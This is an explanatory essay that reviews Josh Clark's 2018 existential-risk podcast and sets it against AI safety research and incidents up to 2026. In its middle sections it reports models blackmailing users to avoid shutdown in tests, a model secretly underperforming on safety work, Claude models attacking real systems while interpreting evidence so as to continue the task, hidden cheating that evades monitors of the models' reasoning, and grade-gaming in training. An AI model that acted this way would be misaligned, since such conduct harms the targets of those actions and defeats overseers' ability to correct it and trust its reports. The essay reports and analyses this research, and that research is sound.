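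Another paper from 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, gives conditions under which a machine would have an incentive to let people keep the off switch. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, an owner who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5.

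The advantage of waiting depends on the AI's doubt and the owner's judgement. If the AI thinks the action is equally likely to be good or bad, it does better to wait as long as the owner chooses wrongly less than 37.5 per cent of the time. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it does better not to consult an owner who is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would often be surer than that, with good reason. The result also would not restrain a paperclip maximizer.

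Today's language models did not learn their behaviour in the way either paper describes, but some have resisted shutdown in tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from the previous year in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were invented, so the results show that models can behave this way but give little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

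Clark also warns that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it is until people could no longer stop it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model has secretly done worse than it could on safety work, though this is far less than hiding its general ability while it waits for an opportunity.

The other reasons concern people. Farquhar compares AI with fossil fuels. Governments have known for decades that burning coal and oil is dangerous, but whole economies depend on them, so stopping quickly would hurt nearly everyone. People who relied on an AI in the same way might hesitate to turn it off even after they saw the danger. This could happen whatever the AI's goals, and something similar has already happened on a small scale. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot. Users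 who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from the chatbot in February 2026. Those users had a newer model to switch to, and it would be harder to persuade hospitals or banks to give up AI altogether.

### Profit and the threat of lawsuits

A company that earns money from an AI has its own reason to leave it running. Clark goes further and says that companies attend only to safety failures that could get them sued. That was too harsh even in 2018. Two years earlier, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a learning machine could cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because it is rewarded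 for seeing no mess. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later helped to found Anthropic.

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better, so nobody had to define a backflip. The technique was meant for goals that people can't write down, and it later became one of the main ways to turn language models into polite and useful assistants. Safety research can therefore also be commercially useful, which complicates Clark's account. But few people did this work in 2018, and he was right that far more effort went into making AI more capable.

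By 2026 the leading companies treat loss of control as part of their job. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company's framework for severe risks dates from May 2024 and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Whitwam (2025), in *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI*, notes that the framework's third version considers models that might ignore attempts to shut them down, the scenario Clark describes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic described its plans in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later published evidence that made its first account look too generous, which a company worried only about lawsuits would have little reason to do.

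Competition still limits what the companies will do. Anthropic says alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities. It supports pacing the development of the most advanced AI, but wants that pacing to be coordinated and verifiable. A company that slowed alone would risk losing customers to its rivals. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety priorities contains no goal for alignment. Clark's complaint is more convincing as a point about competitive pressure than as a claim that companies care only about being sued.

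### What models did in 2026

The incidents behind Anthropic's September assessment are the best evidence so far of its models causing harm outside the laboratory. In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company had suggested that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer look, Anthropic decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It found that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue the task, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish it.

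Claude Mythos 5 was the model that worried Anthropic most. Researchers restarted it from various points in the original run and changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it continued much as before and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Mythos 5 apparently could read the evidence correctly but tended not to when that would have meant abandoning the task.

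Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, tried to evade oversight or had any goal beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. The models were therefore closer to the Ford robot at the start of the episode, which kept working with a man in its path, than to the machines in Clark's account of the off switch, which protect themselves or wait for a chance to act. Unlike the robot, however, the models had information that should have stopped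 them. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent.

One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Google found another way for such monitoring to fail, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's report, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in that reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent is a fair measure of all cheating,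 the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google says it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, because a model that learns to keep its shortcuts out of its reasoning is harder to catch.

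## What the series asked of its listeners and how it was received

Anthropic wants any slowdown in AI to be coordinated and verifiable, but no existing body could make every country comply. Clark addresses this problem in the eighth episode, "Embracing Catastrophe". He proposes a world commission with the power to watch for dangerous research everywhere and stop it by force, then warns that the commission might never give up that power.

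### A commission for the whole world

If one accident anywhere could end humanity, a treaty that binds every country but one gives little protection. Clark expects some governments to act alone. In the next episode, "End", he says that on a strictly rational view, overthrowing such a government, even an elected one, would be "a small price to pay", according to the transcript on Metacast. He concedes that people aren't strictly rational and that an invasion would kill many of them.

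Even the strictly rational case is weaker than he suggests, because invading a nuclear-armed country could itself cause a catastrophe. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky openly accepted this risk in a 2023 essay for *Time*, in which he called on governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

Clark's commission would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. It could become a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that this fear is justified, because citizens of past totalitarian states had freer and richer neighbouring countries to compare their own with and to flee to, while a world government would have no neighbours. He estimated a 5 per cent chance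 that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six, Ord's estimate of the total risk this century, and a commission would halve it. The chance of survival would rise from 10/12 to 11/12. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the commission is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below one in eleven. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance, so the calculation can't determine whether the commission is worth having, but it shows that a fairly small risk of tyranny could cancel a large gain in safety.

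How much surveillance a commission would need also depends on the technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear programmes without watching ordinary citizens, because enriching uranium takes large plants and rare materials. Similar inspections might work for the most advanced AI, because training it takes thousands of expensive chips. A dangerous virus can be made in a small laboratory, and the case for watching everybody is strongest for technologies like this, where the equipment is cheap.

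### Was it too early to worry about AI?

In the same episode Clark answers AI researchers who thought the worry premature. Farquhar compares their position with that of early nuclear researchers. The best-known example is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who in a September 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days, less than twelve years before the first atomic bomb exploded.

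The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the future of his own field, but not that experts are usually wrong in that direction. Physicists have expected fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Farquhar's comparison is better as an argument for preparing early. If making a technology safe takes thirty years of research, people who expect the technology in forty years have only ten years to start that research.

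Many AI researchers already took the risk seriously, so the sceptics Clark was answering did not speak for the whole field. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 45 years until machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The median researcher also gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction, and nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Leading AI companies now plan for loss of control of AI systems, which makes the charge that the worry was premature look even weaker.

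### The bomb and the burning sky

Clark spends about a third of "End" on the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen atoms in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, had Teller and others investigate. They found that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it, even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

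Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. She reported that he had set a limit of three chances in a million, above which the test would not go ahead. Clark is rightly careful with this number, saying that it may have been one in a million and that some of the physicists later insisted there had been no chance at all.

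Clark compares Compton's limit of three in a million with an American's yearly chance of being struck by lightning, which is a little less than one in a million. The comparison understates the stakes, because lightning seldom kills more than one person at a time. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so accepting the limit was, on average, like accepting 6,900 deaths. Counting the ten million billion future lives from Clark's third episode raises the figure to 30 billion.

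Clark's main complaint is that a few people, working in secret and under pressure from the war and their own ambitions, made the decision for everyone. He quotes the physicist H. C. Dudley, who later wrote that "the rest of us did not even know we were sitting in the game". The science was also new, and Clark points out that the bomb was about four times as powerful as its makers had expected. A stronger example came in 1954, when American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. It did contribute, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, spreading fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

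The parallel with AI is imperfect. Teller's group could use known laws of physics to calculate an upper limit on the danger. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a much more capable model will behave, so they can't do the equivalent calculation before they build one.

When Clark applies the lesson to AI, he also overstates what existed in 2018. He speaks of "the vast number of neural nets capable of recursive self improvement" that people create and deploy every day. Two weeks earlier, in the AI episode, he had correctly called machine self-improvement theoretical. A network learns by adjusting its weights during training, which is different from designing a better successor.

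### What Clark asked people to do

Clark first asks listeners to talk about existential risks, read the research and follow people who discuss it online, naming Pearce, Yudkowsky and Farquhar. He then asks them to question the politicians who represent them. Ord explains why this might matter. When he raised existential risk with governments, including Britain's, officials tended to think that saving civilisation was a job for someone more senior and didn't fit a five-year election cycle, but nobody more senior was dealing with it.

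From there, Clark hopes for a movement like environmentalism. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book on the damage pesticides do, came out in 1962, and within ten years governments had begun to set up environmental agencies, including one in the United States in 1970. Ord adds that children now grow up with concern for the environment as an ordinary part of morality, which it was not a generation or two earlier.

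This is an encouraging precedent, but environmentalists could point to harm that had already happened, such as dying birds and an oil slick that caught fire on a Cleveland river in 1969. Clark argues in the third episode that existential risks give no such warning. He also credits the biologist Paul Ehrlich with helping to start the movement. Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never came. Opponents of environmentalism still bring up the failed prediction, which shows how predicting disaster too confidently can hurt a movement.

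Clark says that "the only route through the near future is to do science right." He does not want the public to turn against science, and he wants trained scientists to keep the public's demands well informed. He asks researchers to study the dangers of their own fields and publish what they find. Microbiologists did this when they called for a pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Farquhar says that the Future of Humanity Institute's job was to prod other researchers until they took over the work, and that the sooner it could step back, the better.

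Clark's most ambitious request is for a worldwide effort to settle space. He says people who study existential risk largely agree that it should begin as soon as possible. A colony would help if an asteroid hit the Earth, but it would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build spacecraft. Clark's other reason is that the expansion of the universe carries matter out of reach, so starting early would leave humanity with more of it. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that safety matters far more than speed.

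Clark briefly doubts the promise on which the series rests, that technological maturity will protect us. He says this belief may itself be "nothing more than an example of techno-optimism". Thorstad later developed a similar objection in detail. Clark doesn't pursue the doubt, and elsewhere in the episode he says that people who reach technological maturity will deal with any further risks easily.

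He ends with the thought that life would recover if humans died out, and that another intelligent species might evolve. That may be true after a pandemic, but not after a paperclip maximizer, which would use up the other animals as well.

### Clark's interviews

iHeartMedia's *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018) had promoted the series with a broad list of dangers, but AI dominated the interviews that followed. In TechRadar's *AI could send us back to the stone age*, Clark imagines a version of Google Translate that becomes superintelligent and wants resources that people also need. He thinks a superintelligence could either meet every human need for ever or make us "the chimpanzees of the 21st century". The headline gets him wrong, since his remark about the Stone Age was about climate change. He was explaining that even a setback that severe would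 not be an existential risk, because people could rebuild.

Clark told TechRadar that the first step was to get researchers to admit the problem was real. He was fairer to them on *StarTalk*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast, where he said that the field had taken the problem seriously but that work on friendliness was not keeping up with work on capability. Mullen (2019) announced the *StarTalk* episode for 1 February 2019.

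In StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, Clark calls AI probably the biggest existential risk and says that everybody who warns about such risks agrees. Tyson had planned to answer "asteroid" but preferred Clark's answer. Sam Harris's podcast had already persuaded Tyson that a superintelligence would talk its way out of any confinement. "It gets out every time," Tyson says. His claim overstates the evidence. When Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing the confined AI, with a human volunteer as the guard, he won three games out of five.

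Later in the conversation Clark gives humanity "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity safely, though he describes himself as deeply hopeful. He is gloomier than Ord, the expert who appears most often in his series, who puts humanity's chance of getting through this century at five in six. Clark also says that superintelligence could arrive "at any time" because all the components already exist. Nothing in the AI episode supports this claim. Researchers in 2018 did not have the components of a superintelligence, and the large language models that changed the field came later.

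Clark is candid about his role in Bostrom's plans. Bostrom's assistant told him that Bostrom put every media request through a cost-benefit analysis, and Clark was pleased to have passed it three times. Then he realised that Bostrom "was trying to reach more people" through him. Clark knew that he was helping to spread his main source's ideas, though this doesn't make the series propaganda.

Clark also spoke to Big Think and to Brooklyn Paper before a live show in Brooklyn. In Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, he says he wanted "to raise the alarm without being alarmist", after becoming despondent during his research. He also says we are "toast" unless somebody works out how to program friendliness into AI, and compares releasing AI to leaving loaded guns around without safety catches.

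### Reviews and ratings

Critics seem to have paid the series little attention. A general web search turns up one published review, by Gabriella Rackoff for Quill Podcasting in November 2019, and none in an established newspaper or magazine. Rackoff praises Clark's low-key, factual tone and recommends the episode on the Fermi paradox above all. Rackoff also says that the series has "no guests and no interviews", although that episode alone has three interviewees.

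Go Green Radio (2019) called the series one of the best new podcasts of 2018 when it had Clark on as a guest. This is weak evidence of critical opinion, because much of the blurb copies iHeart's press release. iHeart had written that the risks might come from new technology, but Go Green Radio reversed the meaning by writing that new technology "seeks to address them".

Listeners rated the series highly. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, lists a score of 4.9 out of 5 on Apple's American store, from 6,477 ratings, and the same score on Spotify, from 1,529. Podnews lists 4.9 from 10,379 ratings across four platforms. People who dislike a podcast tend to stop listening without rating it, so these scores mostly reflect those who stayed. Some also rated it early. Chartable reproduces a British review from 7 November 2018, when only three of the ten episodes were out, that says "everything about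 this series is great".

The series has ten thousand ratings, so its audience was probably substantial, but the audience's size is unclear, as are the download figures, chart positions and any awards. The billion downloads mentioned in Clark's interviews were for *Stuff You Should Know*.

The communities most concerned with the subject seem to have barely noticed the series. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, has treated existential risk as a priority for years. On its forum, *A list of EA-related podcasts* names more than two dozen shows but not this one. A reader later added it in a comment, calling it "a really solid and approachable introduction to existential risks". The series does not appear in a search of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Clark had made it for people new to the arguments, which most people there already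 knew.

### What came after

Clark told StarTalk that he planned a weekly follow-up, "a lot more podcast-y", to turn dense academic papers into something the public could use. It doesn't seem to have appeared, at least under the same name. Pod Engine's episode list ends with the December 2018 epilogue, and in 2022 a listener regretted that there were only ten episodes. Clark continued with *Stuff You Should Know*. His interviews about the series date from around its release, so they can't show whether the chatbots that arrived four years later changed his mind.

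Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020 and made the same case more carefully. A discussion on the podcast Clearer Thinking explains its central idea. People who can do only local damage need only local government, but people with the power to affect the whole world need some ability to manage things globally. If a single mistake could be final, humanity also needs enough wisdom never to make it.

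Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a million from asteroids and comets. He would therefore side with Clark over Tyson, since he rates AI as 100,000 times more likely than an asteroid or comet to cause such a catastrophe. His figure for AI is also more than 33,000 times Compton's supposed limit for the bomb. Ord's figures are judgements, though, so calculation can't settle whether his figure for AI is, say, a hundred times too high.

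The book is also more practical than "End". One of its best-known examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare. The office that supports it had four staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments could fix that without a world commission. Ord's later proposals for AI are similarly concrete. Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Toby Ord* lists a long interview whose topics include a proposal that companies build emergency brakes into their AI and a complaint that lamps are regulated much more heavily than AI.

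*The Last Invention*, a 2025 podcast series, takes its title from the line by I. J. Good that Clark had used seven years before, but it handles disagreement very differently from Clark's series. Its co-creator, the journalist Andy Mills, told Info-Tech Research Group that there were eight or nine ways to divide the argument over AI, and that the makers settled on the three camps they thought most influential. These are the "doomers", who think the present race is far too dangerous; the accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible; and the "scouts", who think society can come through safely if it prepares in time.

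Sorting people into camps can make a dispute about evidence look like a matter of picking sides, and someone who fears AI but expects it to arrive slowly doesn't clearly fit into any of them. But it tells listeners from the start that informed people disagree. Clark answered the sceptics in "Embracing Catastrophe" without interviewing any of the AI researchers who shared their doubts.
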